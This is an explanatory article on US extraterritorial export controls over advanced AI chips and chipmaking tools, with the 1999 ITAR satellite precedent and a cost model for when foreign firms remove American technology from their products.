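# Extraterritorial chip export controls and the supply chains built to avoid them

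## How can American law govern a chip made abroad?

Export controls require a government licence before certain goods, software or technology can go to certain countries, firms or uses. Most governments apply them mainly at their own borders. US controls on advanced chips and chipmaking machines also cover goods that a foreign firm makes in a foreign factory and sells to a foreign customer, if American technology helped to make them. Lawyers call such rules extraterritorial because they apply to acts outside the state's own territory. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the US controls. Since 2022 their main target has been China's access to the computing power behind advanced AI.

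A foreign firm that doesn't want to be subject to U.S. export controls can try to stop using American technology. Some European satellite makers tried this when commercial satellites fell under ITAR, the State Department's export rules for military goods. Chip firms now face a similar choice, and its appeal depends a good deal on how the law is worded.

The answer also depends on who makes what. American companies such as Nvidia and AMD design most AI accelerators, the chips built for the arithmetic used to train and run AI models. Huawei designs the best-known Chinese line, Ascend. Designers lay out their circuits with software that comes mostly from two American firms, Synopsys and Cadence, and from the German group Siemens. Few chip designers own a factory. TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the leading designs. Its rivals are Samsung in South Korea and Intel in the United States, and SMIC is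 the main Chinese manufacturer. These factories buy their machines from Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States, Tokyo Electron in Japan, ASML in the Netherlands and a number of smaller suppliers. ASML specialises in lithography machines, which use light to print circuits on silicon. Its extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines print finer features than its older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, and it has never sold an EUV machine to China.

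Because each step of the supply chain has so few suppliers, chips are a natural point for controlling AI. Compute governance means monitoring or limiting AI development through the chips and data centres it needs. Anyone can copy an algorithm in seconds, but training a frontier model, one among the most capable of its time, takes a very large number of accelerators, which are physical objects that draw a lot of power and that an inspector can count. US rules measure a chip's speed as total processing performance (TPP), which is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the operation. A chip that does 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second has a TPP of 8,000. In principle, a government that decides who gets accelerators can learn who is training frontier models and stop some of them, but only for chips its law reaches.

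### Licences and lists

An export licence is BIS's permission for a transaction. Whether a seller needs one depends on two questions. The first is whether the good is "subject to the EAR" (the Export Administration Regulations), which means that BIS has jurisdiction over it. The second is whether this particular sale, to this buyer in this country, requires a licence. People often confuse the two, and BIS's *Part 734*, the chapter of the regulations that sets their scope, warns against doing so. A good can be subject to the EAR without ever needing a licence.

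American export jurisdiction includes everything inside the United States, even goods passing through, and every US-origin good anywhere in the world. Whether a good needs a licence depends largely on BIS's control list, which describes types of goods and gives a reason for controlling each. Goods that are under American jurisdiction but not on the list are labelled EAR99 and usually don't need a licence.

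BIS's *Entity List* names foreign parties, including businesses, research institutions, government bodies and individuals. BIS lists those it reasonably believes to be involved in activities contrary to US security or foreign policy, or to pose a significant risk of involvement. Anyone sending a listed party the items specified in its entry needs a licence first. Much of the extraterritorial reach comes from numbered footnotes attached to some entries.

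### Counting the parts, or looking at the factory

A foreign-made item that contains controlled American parts is subject to the de minimis rule, which exempts it from US export law if its controlled US content is no more than a set share of its value. The limit is 25% for most destinations, including China, and 10% for a few embargoed countries, such as Iran and Cuba. If a German machine worth $10 million contains $2 million of controlled American parts, the share is 20%. Under this rule alone, its maker could ship it to China without permission from BIS, but not to Iran.

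For some goods, the permitted share of US content is zero. BIS applies this limit to certain chipmaking machines bound for China if they contain even one US-origin chip of a type on the control list, unless they fall under particular exclusions from the licence requirement. In other cases, a manufacturer can lower the US share by replacing American parts, for example by using a Swiss pump instead of an American one.

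The foreign direct product rule (FDPR) is much harder to manage, because under it the parts don't matter. It puts a foreign-made item under US export law because US technology, software or equipment was used to make it. There are several versions of the rule, and each combines three tests:

- what the product is;
- what made it;
- where, or to whom, it is going.

That version applies only if an item meets all three tests. It can meet the second test in two ways.

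One way a chip made abroad can fall under American law is by being the direct product of listed American technology or software. BIS's *Section 734.9 Foreign “Direct Product” Rules (FDPR)* (2024), a table comparing the rule's versions, defines a direct product as the immediate result of using the technology or software. A chip laid out with American design software is the obvious candidate.

An item also meets the test if it comes from a plant, or from a "major component" of a plant, that is itself a direct product of listed American technology. "Major component" means equipment essential to production, including testing equipment. BIS (2022) explained that it treats equipment involved in any production stage as essential, so the term covers more than the main production line. A machine built in Asia from American technology also counts.

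A chip factory may have hundreds of machines, one of which is an American instrument that checks wafers for defects. The finished chip contains nothing American, so its de minimis share is 0%, but it still meets the "what made it" test. Since the leading factories all use American machines, almost every chip they make meets this test, and any limits on the rule's reach must come from its other two tests. Teter, in *Out of Control* (2026), a comment in the *Chicago Journal of International Law*, describes the test as working by "contamination", which seems about right.

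Under versions of the rule that BIS added in December 2024, a foreign chipmaking machine also meets the test if it contains a chip from a factory with such equipment. A toolmaker could remove every American part from its product and still fall under US law because of a cheap controller chip made in Taiwan.

### One accelerator and three buyers

Suppose a European firm designs an accelerator with American software, and a Taiwanese factory makes it on a line that includes American machines. The chip has no American parts and has never been in the United States, so neither the ordinary grounds of jurisdiction nor the de minimis route applies. That leaves the FDPR, and the first version to check is the one for advanced computing.

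American jurisdiction over a chip made abroad depends on what kind of product it is, what it was made with and where it is going. The control list's entry for AI chips, 3A090, covers certain combinations of TPP and performance density, which is roughly how much speed fits into a given area of silicon. Suppose an accelerator is fast enough to be covered. It was made with American software and American machines, either of which would meet the second test. BIS's current text accepts any destination worldwide, so the accelerator is under American jurisdiction wherever it is going.

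The first buyer, a German company, needs no licence because Germany is not among the countries for which BIS requires one. For a while it did need one on paper, because the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 created a worldwide licence requirement. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (BIS, 2026), in force since 19 November 2026, formally removed it. The law firm Morrison Foerster notes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) that the worldwide scope of the FDPR survived the repeal. US jurisdiction therefore remains global, but a licence is now required only for particular countries, owners and uses.

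If the German buyer's ultimate parent company has its headquarters in China, the sale needs a licence even though the chip never leaves Germany. If the buyer is an independent firm that later resells the accelerator to Shanghai, it must apply for a licence for the resale. For a buyer in Singapore or Malaysia, the first sale would have needed a licence. The November rule extended the licence requirement to those two countries, along with Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, because of the risk that chips sent there would be passed on to forbidden users. The rule exempts sales to buyers with an American parent if the seller files reports.

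The second buyer is an ordinary company in China that is not on any list. The sale requires a licence because China is in Country Group D:5, BIS's group for countries under a US arms embargo, and the advanced computing version of the rule is meant for accelerators like this one.

The third buyer is on the Entity List, and its entry carries footnote 4. It needs a licence for the same reason as before, and also for a second reason that would be enough on its own. BIS requires a licence for foreign-made items covered by the footnote 4 version of the rule whatever the destination, whether the firm takes delivery in Shanghai or in Munich. The kind of product doesn't matter either. If the accelerator were replaced with a slow washing-machine chip from the same Taiwanese line, the ordinary Chinese company could probably buy it freely, unless it meant to use it for something like a supercomputer,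 but the footnote 4 firm would still need a licence.

Suppose one of these companies wants to be free of all this.

- Design-out means replacing a controlled American technology with a comparable one from another source.
- Design-around means using a different technical approach that no longer needs the controlled technology.
- Diversion means moving controlled goods to a forbidden user or place, as smugglers do, with the goods themselves unchanged.
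- Remote use means renting computing power over a network from chips that stay in a permitted country.

Only design-out and design-around take American technology out of the supply chain. Design-out would be hard for the European designer. Even if it changed its software, the chip would still fall under the rule because of the machines in the Taiwanese factory. For a Chinese customer, remote use was long the easier option. The law firm Wiley Rein recounts in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that BIS advised in 2009, and again in 2014, that cloud computing fell outside its regulations. The November rule narrows that option.

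### How the rule grew

Teter traces the FDPR to 1959, when it was a Cold War measure against military products that foreigners made with American know-how. It stayed close to that purpose for sixty years and caused little controversy. That changed in August 2020, when BIS issued a rule, tied to footnote 1 of the Entity List, to cut Huawei off from chips that foreign factories made for it. The rule dropped the product test, so it covered any item made with the help of listed American technology if Huawei was a party to the deal.

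The versions that matter most for chips are these:

| Version | Added | Foreign-made product | Where or to whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| National security | 1959, in its first form | Goods on the control list for national-security reasons | A set of countries that includes China |
| Entity List, footnote 1 | 2020 | Anything | Huawei and its listed affiliates |
| Entity List, footnote 4 | 2022 | Anything | Listed firms that BIS connects with Chinese AI and supercomputing |
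| Advanced computing | 2022 | AI chips above set performance levels, and computers containing them | At first China, later more countries, now anywhere |
| Supercomputer | 2022 | Anything | Supercomputers in China or Macau |
| Chipmaking equipment | December 2024 | Certain advanced machines | Macau and countries under a US arms embargo, China among them |
| Entity List, footnote 5 | December 2024 | Many other chipmaking machines | Listed chipmakers, and now also plants in those countries that make advanced chips |

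In August 2024, BIS listed ten foreign direct product rules, including those aimed at Russia, Iran and military goods. By April 2026 the regulations had thirteen. The thirteenth concerned the weights of AI models, which are the numbers a model learns in training. The November 2026 rule abolished the control-list entry it depended on.

BIS has put the largest expansion so far on hold. The affiliates rule, which it published in September 2025, would extend Entity List restrictions to any foreign company that listed firms own by 50% or more, directly or indirectly, alone or together. Teter estimates that this would add tens of thousands of companies. Oddly, the rule would cover a company that is half British-owned and half split among fifty listed firms, even if none of the fifty had any real say in it, but not a company with a single listed owner holding 49%.

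Six weeks after publishing the rule, BIS suspended it for a year as part of a bargain in which China held back its own export controls on rare earths. The rule was due to return on 9 November 2026, but BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) postpones it to 10 January 2027. According to Global Times' *China extends suspension of measures on 11 US entities for two months* (2026), a report in Chinese state media, Beijing extended its own suspension of measures against eleven American entities for the same two months, citing trade talks the two governments held in September.

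### Is it legal?

A state normally can't regulate what foreigners sell to each other abroad. The United States justifies doing so on national security grounds, and international law leaves room for this. Under the protective principle, a state may regulate foreigners' conduct abroad when that conduct is directed against its security. Trade treaties also have security exceptions. The policy case is that many chips and computers have both civilian and military uses, so the danger depends partly on who buys them. In its November 2026 rule, BIS cites weapons development, cyber-espionage and disinformation among the things a rival could do with advanced AI.

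Teter accepts this reasoning for the versions that name dangerous products, so by that standard the American claim over the accelerator in the example is fairly safe. But Teter argues that the Entity List versions, which cover the washing-machine chip, probably violate international law, or soon will, because governments that invoke security must do so in good faith. In 2019 a World Trade Organization panel took that position in a dispute between Ukraine and Russia, holding that states may not relabel trade interests as security interests. Teter sees signs of relabelling in the American rules because they cover goods that nobody thinks dangerous, such as old laptops and robot vacuum cleaners, and because the government traded away the affiliates rule for an economic concession.

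The rules' reach can also be disputed under domestic law. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute behind all these rules, gives the president power over items "subject to the jurisdiction of the United States". It also calls for unilateral controls to be limited to specific security and foreign-policy interests. Teter reads the quoted phrase as letting the executive control only what was already under American jurisdiction, not extend that jurisdiction. When a statute is ambiguous, American courts also prefer the reading that keeps the country within international law.

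Teter treats footnotes 1, 4 and 5 as having no product limit, but footnote 5 covers only listed types of chipmaking equipment, so the complaint about vacuum cleaners doesn't apply to it. The bargaining argument is suggestive, and the matching two-month extensions of November 2026 fit it well. Still, a government can believe in a security measure and give it up for something it values more, and rare earths go into weapons as well as cars. The point about breadth seems the hardest to answer. If a product is harmless enough to sell to everyone else in China, the case for controlling it rests entirely on the buyer, and the affiliates rule would extend that reasoning to thousands of buyers who haven't been examined individually.

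No court or tribunal is likely to rule on any of this soon. The United States no longer accepts the compulsory jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice. It has also blocked appointments to the WTO's appeals body for years, so a losing party can keep a decision from taking effect by appealing it. At home, a federal appeals court read the 2018 act broadly in 2022, in a case about a textile company that BIS had listed over human rights. Judges also rarely second-guess the executive on security. Teter would like to see a challenge succeed but says that is unlikely.

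Companies therefore have to treat the rule as binding, and the penalties for breaking it are large. Seagate, a disk-drive maker incorporated in Ireland, used machines in Singapore to coat its disks and sold the finished drives to Huawei. The drives were classified as EAR99, the least sensitive category, but the machines were a direct product of listed American technology, so footnote 1 applied. In 2023 Seagate settled with BIS for about $300 million. Teter expects such risks to drive foreign businesses away from American technology if the rule keeps expanding, but gives no example of a firm that has already left.

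## What happened when satellites were put under arms-export rules?

Commercial satellites are the usual example of an industry that did try to stop using American technology. In 1999 the United States moved them back under its arms-export rules, known as ITAR, and within a few years a French company was selling a satellite advertised as "ITAR-free". How much business American firms lost as a result is still in dispute.

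### The launch failures

China began launching foreign satellites in 1990, at low prices and with mixed results. *China* (Kan, 2003), a chronology for the Congressional Research Service, lists the failures. In 1992 one Long March rocket stalled while trying to launch a satellite built by the American company Hughes, and another exploded with a second Hughes satellite on board. A third Hughes satellite, Apstar-2, blew up with its rocket in January 1995. On 15 February 1996 a new model, the Long March 3B, took off carrying Intelsat 708, which the American company Loral had built for the satellite operator Intelsat.

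The Cox Report, from a House committee's inquiry into how China acquired American technology, covers this crash in a chapter available on GovInfo. The rocket tipped over before clearing the tower, flew roughly level with the ground and hit a hillside after 22 seconds. The explosion destroyed a nearby village. Chinese officials reported six deaths, while other accounts put the number at about 100.

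An insurance broker then reportedly told China Great Wall, the state launch company, that insurers wouldn't cover further launches without an outside review of China's own investigation. China Great Wall invited Loral and Hughes to take part, and a Loral vice president chaired the group. China had blamed a broken wire in the inner frame of the rocket's inertial measurement unit, which tracks its orientation. The reviewers thought this didn't explain the flight data and named two other possible locations for the fault. In May 1996 Loral faxed their report to China without getting a licence or showing it to the US government. Chinese engineers tested all three possibilities and traced the fault to one of the two locations the reviewers had named.

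Kan explains that the advice was sensitive because the Long March rockets share their boosters with Chinese intercontinental missiles. American officials disagreed about how much it had helped China. The Defense Department thought it had "very likely" led China to the true cause. A 1998 interagency review concluded only that China may have found the cause sooner, and the reviewers' main technical concern was that Chinese engineers had seen how Western firms diagnose failures. Loral maintained that the harm was minimal. The House Select Committee's *Satellite Launches in the PRC*, the Cox Report's chapter on Hughes, found that Hughes had also exceeded its licences when it helped investigate earlier failures. Beijing rejected all this in a rebuttal that includes the chapter *Clumsy Distortion of the Facts* (FAS, 1999). Loral settled for $20 million in 2002, and Hughes and Boeing settled for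 $32 million in 2003.

Some members of Congress blamed the Clinton administration, which in 1996 had moved commercial satellites from the State Department to the less restrictive Commerce Department. That doesn't fit the Intelsat crash very well, because State issued Loral's licences for that launch, in 1992 and 1993, and the trouble was that neither allowed Loral to investigate a failure. Still, the news stories and hearings of 1998 prompted Congress to pass a law that year returning satellites to State, effective 15 March 1999. Later accounts, including official ones, attribute the law to the Cox Report, but by Kan's dates Congress passed it before the committee approved that report on 30 December 1998.

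### One American part controls the whole satellite

ITAR applies to everything on the US Munitions List, which after the change included every commercial satellite and its components. An American company needed the State Department's permission at nearly every stage of a foreign sale. It needed a technical assistance agreement before it could start a technical discussion with a customer.

The rules also affected foreign satellite makers, because ITAR has no equivalent of the de minimis rule. A part on the Munitions List stays under State's control even inside a foreign product, which lawyers call the "see-through" rule. Suppose a French satellite worth $150 million contains one listed American component worth $5,000, or about 0.003% of the satellite's value. A de minimis test would ignore that share, but under ITAR the French company needs State's approval to send the whole satellite abroad.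 If the destination is China, State will refuse because of the arms embargo. State also controls military articles that foreigners make from American technical data, much as the foreign direct product rule does for commercial goods.

A foreign company that wants to sell a satellite to a forbidden customer has to replace all the listed American parts in it. Replacing 90% of them achieves nothing, since even one remaining part brings the satellite under ITAR.

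### A satellite for Chinese rockets

Alcatel Space, which later became Thales Alenia Space, began marketing an ITAR-free satellite in 2002, according to *The Myth of "ITAR-Free"* (Hoffner, 2020), a commentary for the Center for Strategic and International Studies. A Chinese rocket launched the first one on 12 April 2005. It belonged to the Spacebus 4000 family, and the company called such versions "unrestricted".

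The buyers of ITAR-free satellites were customers who wanted a Chinese launch, and many were Chinese themselves. European governments let their companies sell satellites to China, so American parts were the only legal obstacle. Customers content with a European or American rocket had little reason to buy an ITAR-free satellite, which could well cost more. SpaceNews reported about ten years after the change in the law that the American suppliers often had large production runs and low prices. A European, Japanese or South Korean replacement part could be substantially more expensive, depending on the exchange rate.

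By then Thales Alenia had sold two complete ITAR-free satellites and several payloads (the working electronics of a satellite) for launch on Chinese rockets. Some satellite builders called the advantage minor. Thales Alenia's chief executive, Reynald Seznec, told Satellite News (2011) that the unrestricted market came to about one satellite and one payload a year, and that he didn't consider this a significant part of the world total. Seznec had some reason to play it down, since the State Department was investigating the product line around then, but his figure is close to what the company had sold.

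Arianespace, the European launch firm, was one of the clearer winners. ESA's director of launchers called it a paradox that ITAR had protected the company, which presumably picked up customers who would otherwise have gone to China.

There was also a slower effort, less connected to China, to replace individual American components. ESA's quality engineers complained that ITAR forbade them to look inside American components, so they couldn't investigate when one failed in orbit. ESA and the German space agency paid the German firm OHB to develop a small communications satellite that was eventually meant to be ITAR-free. After ESA spent a year studying ITAR's effects, a star tracker, an instrument that works out a satellite's orientation from the stars, was redesigned with French parts in place of American ones. Public money supported a good deal of this design-out.

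### Counting the damage

Most of the numbers in this debate come from the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Defense Industrial Base Assessment* (2007), for which BIS surveyed the industry. Its best-known finding is that the US share of global satellite manufacturing revenue fell from 63% in 1996–98 to 41% in 2002–05. It also gives a share of 42% for 2002–06, but the difference is only rounding, because the annual revenues give about 41.5% for both periods.

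The laboratory also counted the commercial communications satellites that reached orbit, and this makes the fall look rather different:

| US share of | Before the change | 1999–2001 | 2002–06 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite manufacturing revenue | 63% (1996–98) | 52% | 42% |
| Commercial communications satellites launched | 84% (1994–98) | 79% | 65% |
| The same, high-orbit satellites only | 72% (1994–98) | 66% | 62% |

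The last row covers geosynchronous satellites, the large, expensive ones whose orbits match the Earth's rotation. It excludes the many small satellites that American companies built in the late 1990s for phone networks such as Iridium. The laboratory considered this row the better guide to manufacturers' competitiveness. It shows a loss of ten percentage points, about half the loss suggested by the revenue figures.

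The survey went to 274 companies and business units, which were legally required to answer, and 202 did. They reported losing $2.35 billion in sales to ITAR licensing between 2003 and 2006. That was about 1% of the industry's revenue or, by Hoffner's calculation, 17% of its foreign sales. Over a third of the companies reported some effect from ITAR-free competition. The Aerospace Industries Association, a trade group that was lobbying for reform, estimated $21 billion in lost satellite revenue from 1999 to 2009, according to Space Daily's *AIA Welcomes Export Control Review of Space Systems and Components*. That is about $1.9 billion a year, more than three times the rate the companies reported.

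The State Department refused only about 1% of licence applications, but delays were a bigger problem. The average wait for a technical assistance agreement rose from 52 days in 2003 to 106 in 2006, and companies couldn't take part in bidding while they waited. Small suppliers suffered most, with compliance costs of around 8% of their foreign sales, compared with 1% for the big contractors. Some had stopped trying to export. So even a foreign buyer who expected to get the licence eventually could have good reason to look elsewhere.

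The companies' total space sales still grew by 44% from 2003 to 2006, and none reported laying anyone off because of export controls. They also gave other reasons for losing business abroad. The most common reason they wrote in for foreign competitors' success was European preference for European goods. Price was a factor for 37% of the competing products.

The second survey is the Bureau of Industry and Security's *U.S. Space Industry "Deep Dive" Assessment* (2014). Of its 3,780 respondents, 995 had used the export control system for space goods or services. They estimated that they lost between $988 million and $2 billion in sales over 2009–12, or roughly $250–500 million a year. The comparable figure from the first survey was $588 million a year, from far fewer companies. Because the questions differed, this is only weak evidence that the damage declined, and it is no evidence that the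 damage grew.

People often quote this survey for the 257 respondents who said export controls had led foreigners to design out or avoid American space products. Hoffner's table of the results puts 22.5% beside that number, but 257 is 7% of all respondents and 26% of the 995 exporters. The percentage makes sense if it covers only exporters, about 224 of whom would have given this answer, with the other 33 or so responses coming from organisations that weren't exporting at the time. Either way, a nontrivial minority reported the effect.

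One respondent commented that some foreign customers were "willing to pay a higher price" to avoid an American supplier under export controls. Another said European buyers had asked local firms to copy its products. Those firms could then sell the copies everywhere, including in the United States, and the larger market lowered their costs. A third respondent, which had a foreign parent company, had developed a non-American circuit so that its French product would not fall under ITAR.

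All of this evidence comes from American sellers, who were guessing at their lost customers' reasons and reporting to an agency they hoped would loosen the rules. They would know if a buyer had stopped calling, but they might easily blame ITAR for a sale they had lost on price. The star tracker and the OHB satellite are better evidence that design-out happened, because the change there was on the buyer's side, but they don't show how common it was.

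### Was it really ITAR?

Hoffner thinks the whole story is overstated. Hoffner points out that the market-share figures in official studies end before 2009, and that by 2009 the American share was already returning to its earlier level. In 2013, while satellites were still under ITAR, it reached 69%, higher than before the change.

The industry records a satellite's revenue in the year of its launch, usually at least three years after the order. The 63% share of 1996–98 therefore comes largely from satellites that customers ordered in the early 1990s, when ITAR also applied. Half the fall in revenue share, from 63% to 52%, had happened by 1999–2001. Hoffner doesn't spell this out, but customers must have ordered most of the satellites launched in those years before March 1999, so the new law can't have put them off.

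Hoffner's alternative explanation is the dot-com crash. Iridium and its rival Globalstar went bankrupt, and a third company, Teledesic, cancelled its planned constellation. The slump was worldwide, but it could still lower the American share because American manufacturers had supplied most of these networks. The crash probably explains a good part of the drop, but it explains less of the ten-point fall in high-orbit satellites, which weren't part of that boom.

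Hoffner also argues that Europe and China were bound to build up their space industries anyway, for reasons of security and employment, and asks why, if ITAR was the cause, Europe didn't invest more in the 1980s, when the same rules applied. The question is fair, but the rules weren't quite the same. In the 1990s American satellites could still fly on Chinese rockets if the president signed a waiver. The last such waiver that Kan records dates from 1998, and from September 2001 sanctions over missile sales banned satellite exports to China outright. The department in charge changed after 1999 and, more importantly, so did access to Chinese launches. The fact that the American share held up under the older ITAR is therefore weak evidence about the effect of the newer one.

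The revenue data behind the 69% figure include government satellites, so a Pentagon order that no European firm could have won counts towards the American share. A few expensive military satellites in one year could raise that share a good deal. This problem applies equally to the 63% and 41% figures, and it's a reason not to base either side of the argument on revenue. Hoffner also concedes that the American share might have been even higher without ITAR.

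On balance, Hoffner seems right that market share doesn't show much harm from ITAR, but some foreign firms clearly did replace particular American parts.

### The American parts inside

The "ITAR-free" satellite contained ITAR parts. The State Department investigated for several years, and by 2013 Thales Alenia had given up the product line. At first the company blamed the department, accusing it of adding ordinary components to the Munitions List to stop sales to China. ESA officials said much the same.

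In August 2013 Thales Alenia changed its account in a statement that SpaceNews printed in full. It now said that from about 2000 a number of American suppliers had labelled their components as commercial or dual-use goods under Commerce's rules when they were defence articles under ITAR, and that it had relied on those labels. It also said the State Department had concluded that any violations were the suppliers' and that Thales Alenia's own compliance system was sound. The statement mentioned no penalties, but Hoffner reports that the State Department later fined several American suppliers, including Aeroflex of New York.

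It's hard to know how much weight to give the new account, because Thales Alenia still depended on American components, and so on State's goodwill, and the statement cleared the company of blame. Its earlier complaint may also have had some merit, since the line between military and ordinary components was notoriously unclear. In the 2014 survey, one American company turned down a Canadian order for magnets because it couldn't work out whether ITAR covered them, even though the customer said it didn't.

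On either account, the "ITAR-free" satellites contained American parts throughout, which the company believed fell under Commerce's looser rules. It had designed the satellites to avoid only the parts that ITAR controlled, and a later ruling on which parts those were was enough to undo that work.

This also weakens one of Hoffner's arguments. Hoffner notes that almost nobody was selling ITAR-free satellites by 2014 and takes this as a sign that they hardly mattered. But the product disappeared after an investigation found that it broke the law, so its absence reflects enforcement and is very little evidence of low demand. Seznec's estimate of one satellite a year better supports Hoffner's conclusion.

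### The reform that left China out

In a law for the 2013 fiscal year, Congress let the president loosen the rules, and most of the changes took effect on 10 November 2014. According to the FAA's official slides, *Export Control Reform Spacecraft/Satellites* (2014), commercial communications satellites and thousands of types of parts went back to Commerce, while military satellites and sixteen technologies with critical military uses stayed under ITAR. Help with launches and launch failures, the activity that had caused the trouble in 1996, also stayed under ITAR, whoever owned the satellite.

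For most destinations, foreign satellites now came under the ordinary 25% de minimis limit. The see-through rule no longer covered certain listed parts once a manufacturer had built them into a satellite subject to Commerce's export controls. British and Japanese customers now had much less reason to avoid American components.

The permitted share of American content was zero for China. Congress had made this a condition of the reform, and Commerce adopted a policy of refusing any licence for satellites or parts going there. Kevin Wolf, the Commerce official who oversaw the reform, described the ban as covering American content "regardless of significance", even inside a foreign-made item. The reform therefore removed the see-through rule for customers who had mostly found it a nuisance, but in effect kept it for China, the one market that had made an ITAR-free satellite worth building. A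 European firm that wanted to use a Chinese rocket in 2015 faced the same choice as Alcatel had in 2002.

The United States has continued to loosen the rules for allies. In October 2024, according to Akin Gump's *First Significant Changes in Over a Decade to US Export Controls* (2024), BIS removed licence requirements for many spacecraft parts going to more than thirty allied countries, and for some complete spacecraft going to Australia, Canada and Britain.

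Thales Alenia is still a large customer of American suppliers. In *Thales Alenia Space*, a report from an industry conference in April 2026, the space journalist Peter de Selding wrote that the company spends more than $100 million a year in the United States. The company called American export rules a risk it had learned to deal with, and expected no near-term reduction in its American content.

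The satellite precedent gives limited support to the claim that extraterritorial controls drive American technology out of foreign products. Some firms did replace American parts where one part could lose them an entire market, or where a government wanted a domestic supplier and was willing to pay for one. Those replacement components may also be the most lasting effect, because a supplier that ESA has helped to set up can keep competing after the rule that prompted it is gone. But the company that went furthest never eliminated its American parts, sold about one complete satellite a year and then stopped. It may have stopped because American components are hard to replace, or because the reforms removed most of the reason to try, and its current spending doesn't show which.

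## When does a firm remove American technology, and why is that harder for chips?

Alcatel redesigned a satellite because American law closed one market to it, and few sales followed. A firm thinking about the same step can compare two yearly costs. If it keeps its American technology, it may lose the profit on sales that BIS blocks, and it has to pay for lawyers, licence applications and record-keeping. If it removes the technology, it pays for a redesign and then has to live with a substitute that may be worse or more expensive. Leaving makes sense if

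**pB + C > R/T + L**

- B is the yearly profit on the sales a rule could block, and p is the chance that it does block them.
- C is the yearly cost of compliance.
- R is the one-off cost of the redesign, and T is the number of years the firm expects to benefit from it.
- L is the yearly loss from using an inferior substitute.

This leaves out interest, and it assumes that the redesign really does free the product from American law.

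In an invented example, a European company makes measuring instruments with American sensors. It earns €40 million a year in China, sees a 10% chance of losing that market, and spends €2 million a year on compliance. Switching to Japanese sensors would cost €60 million, or €10 million a year over six years. Those sensors are slightly worse, so using them would cost another €5 million a year. Keeping the American sensors therefore has an expected cost of €6 million a year (10% of €40 million, plus €2 million), compared with €15 million a year for switching, so the company keeps them.

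Then American officials start talking about a stricter rule, and the company raises its estimate of the chance of a ban from 10% to 40%. The expected cost of staying is now €18 million a year, while leaving still costs €15 million, so the company should start the redesign even though BIS hasn't blocked a single sale. Leaving becomes cheaper once the chance of a ban passes 32.5%. Lead times strengthen the case for starting early. If the redesign takes three years and the company waits for the ban before starting, it loses €120 million of profit in the meantime.

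The risk can also grow without any new rule. BIS used to raise its performance limits as technology improved, which allowed sales of older generations of chips. In the Hinrich Foundation's *Chipping away at global semiconductor supply chains* (2023), William Reinsch, who once ran US export controls, and Emily Benson point out that the Biden administration intended to keep the October 2022 limits fixed. Fixed limits cover more products every year, so a company whose chip is just below the limits today can expect its next chip to exceed them.

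Uncertainty can also be a reason to wait, because a firm may redesign for the wrong rule. The first Trump administration considered a large cut in the American content allowed in foreign goods, with Huawei in mind. Ten trade associations warned that this could drive innovation out of the country, according to FreightWaves' *US exporters attempt to head off new content restrictions*. A foreign supplier to Huawei might reasonably have halved its American content in response to the proposal. That redesign would have been wasted, because the general limit for China is still 25%, and in August 2020 BIS instead introduced a version of the foreign direct product rule against Huawei, which applies regardless of how much American content a product has.

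The instrument maker can account for the chance that its redesign fails. At a 40% risk of a ban, a redesign with an even chance of working would cost €15 million a year to avoid, on average, half of an €18 million cost, or €9 million. The redesign needs about an 83% chance of success to be worth starting.

### Paying to comply

Compliance costs can lead a foreign company to stop using American technology even if the Bureau of Industry and Security would approve every sale. Its *De Minimis U.S. Content in Foreign Made Items* (2008) simplified the content calculation partly to reduce this pressure on foreign manufacturers to "design out" American items.

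The fullest evidence on these costs dates from 1987, when the controls mainly targeted the Soviet bloc. *Balancing the National Interest*, a report by a National Academies expert panel, surveyed American high-technology companies, and 170 replied. Of these, 38% had existing customers who said they would prefer a non-American supplier to avoid the controls, and 26% had lost deals with customers in friendly countries. The panel noted that some people already called this process "de-Americanization". As sellers, the respondents had the same temptation as the American satellite companies to blame the rules for lost sales.

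The chapter on costs in the National Academies' *An Assessment of U.S. National Security Export Controls* reports that, by the Commerce Department's count, a licence took 27 days on average in early 1986, but about one application in twenty took more than 100. One American company applied to sell a $450,000 spectrometer to a medical research institute in Eastern Europe. The instrument wasn't on the control list, but it needed a licence because of its processors and its 30-megabyte disk drives, which factories in several countries were making by the million. Approval took 910 days, during which a German competitor sold several similar systems to customers in the bloc. Some buyers began to insist on contracts they could cancel if a licence didn't arrive within a reasonable time.

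Consultants working for the panel estimated that the controls cost the American economy $9.3 billion in 1985. Lost sales to friendly countries made up $5.9 billion of this, and lost sales to the Soviet bloc only $1.4 billion. The panel treated the total as a first approximation, and it rests on many assumptions. If the estimate is even roughly right, the controls cost American companies more by making them inconvenient suppliers to friendly countries than by blocking sales to the bloc.

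Many foreign firms could ignore the rules, which was cheaper than redesigning their products. American companies and their foreign affiliates filed about 90% by value of the applications to re-export American goods, although trade within such companies was only 30–40% of US exports. The National Academies panel inferred that independent foreign firms were either unaware of the requirement or casual about it. Most allied governments refused to help enforce it. A firm that never applies for a licence has little reason to remove American technology. Seagate's $300 million settlement suggests that ignoring the rules is now much riskier, at least for companies that need American business.

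### Some of the parts, or all of the tools

Under a content limit, a firm can benefit from replacing only some of its American parts. Suppose a machine worth $10 million contains $3 million of controlled American parts, a share of 30%. If the manufacturer replaces $500,000 worth of them with foreign parts at the same price, the share falls to 25%, and the machine can be sold to China under the de minimis rule. The manufacturer can choose the parts that are easiest to replace and keep the American component that nobody else makes well.

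Before March 1987, any American content put a foreign product under US export law. The Bureau of Industry and Security says the government introduced thresholds for American content to calm a major trade dispute with allies, who objected to American claims over goods that contained only trivial amounts. The thresholds made partial removal worthwhile, though they also exempted products from many firms that had removed nothing.

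Satellite makers had a harder task under ITAR because they had to replace every listed part, but those parts were all inside a product they were designing themselves. For chips, the foreign direct product rule extends to the software a designer uses and the machines in another company's factory.

| Rule | What the firm must remove | What can stay | Legal gain from removing half |
|---|---|---|---|
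| De minimis, 25% limit | Enough controlled parts to get down to 25% | The remaining American parts | Often complete |
| ITAR | Every part on the Munitions List | Unlisted American parts, under Commerce's rules | None |
| Foreign direct product rule | Listed design software and technology, and every essential machine derived from them | American technology that isn't listed | None |

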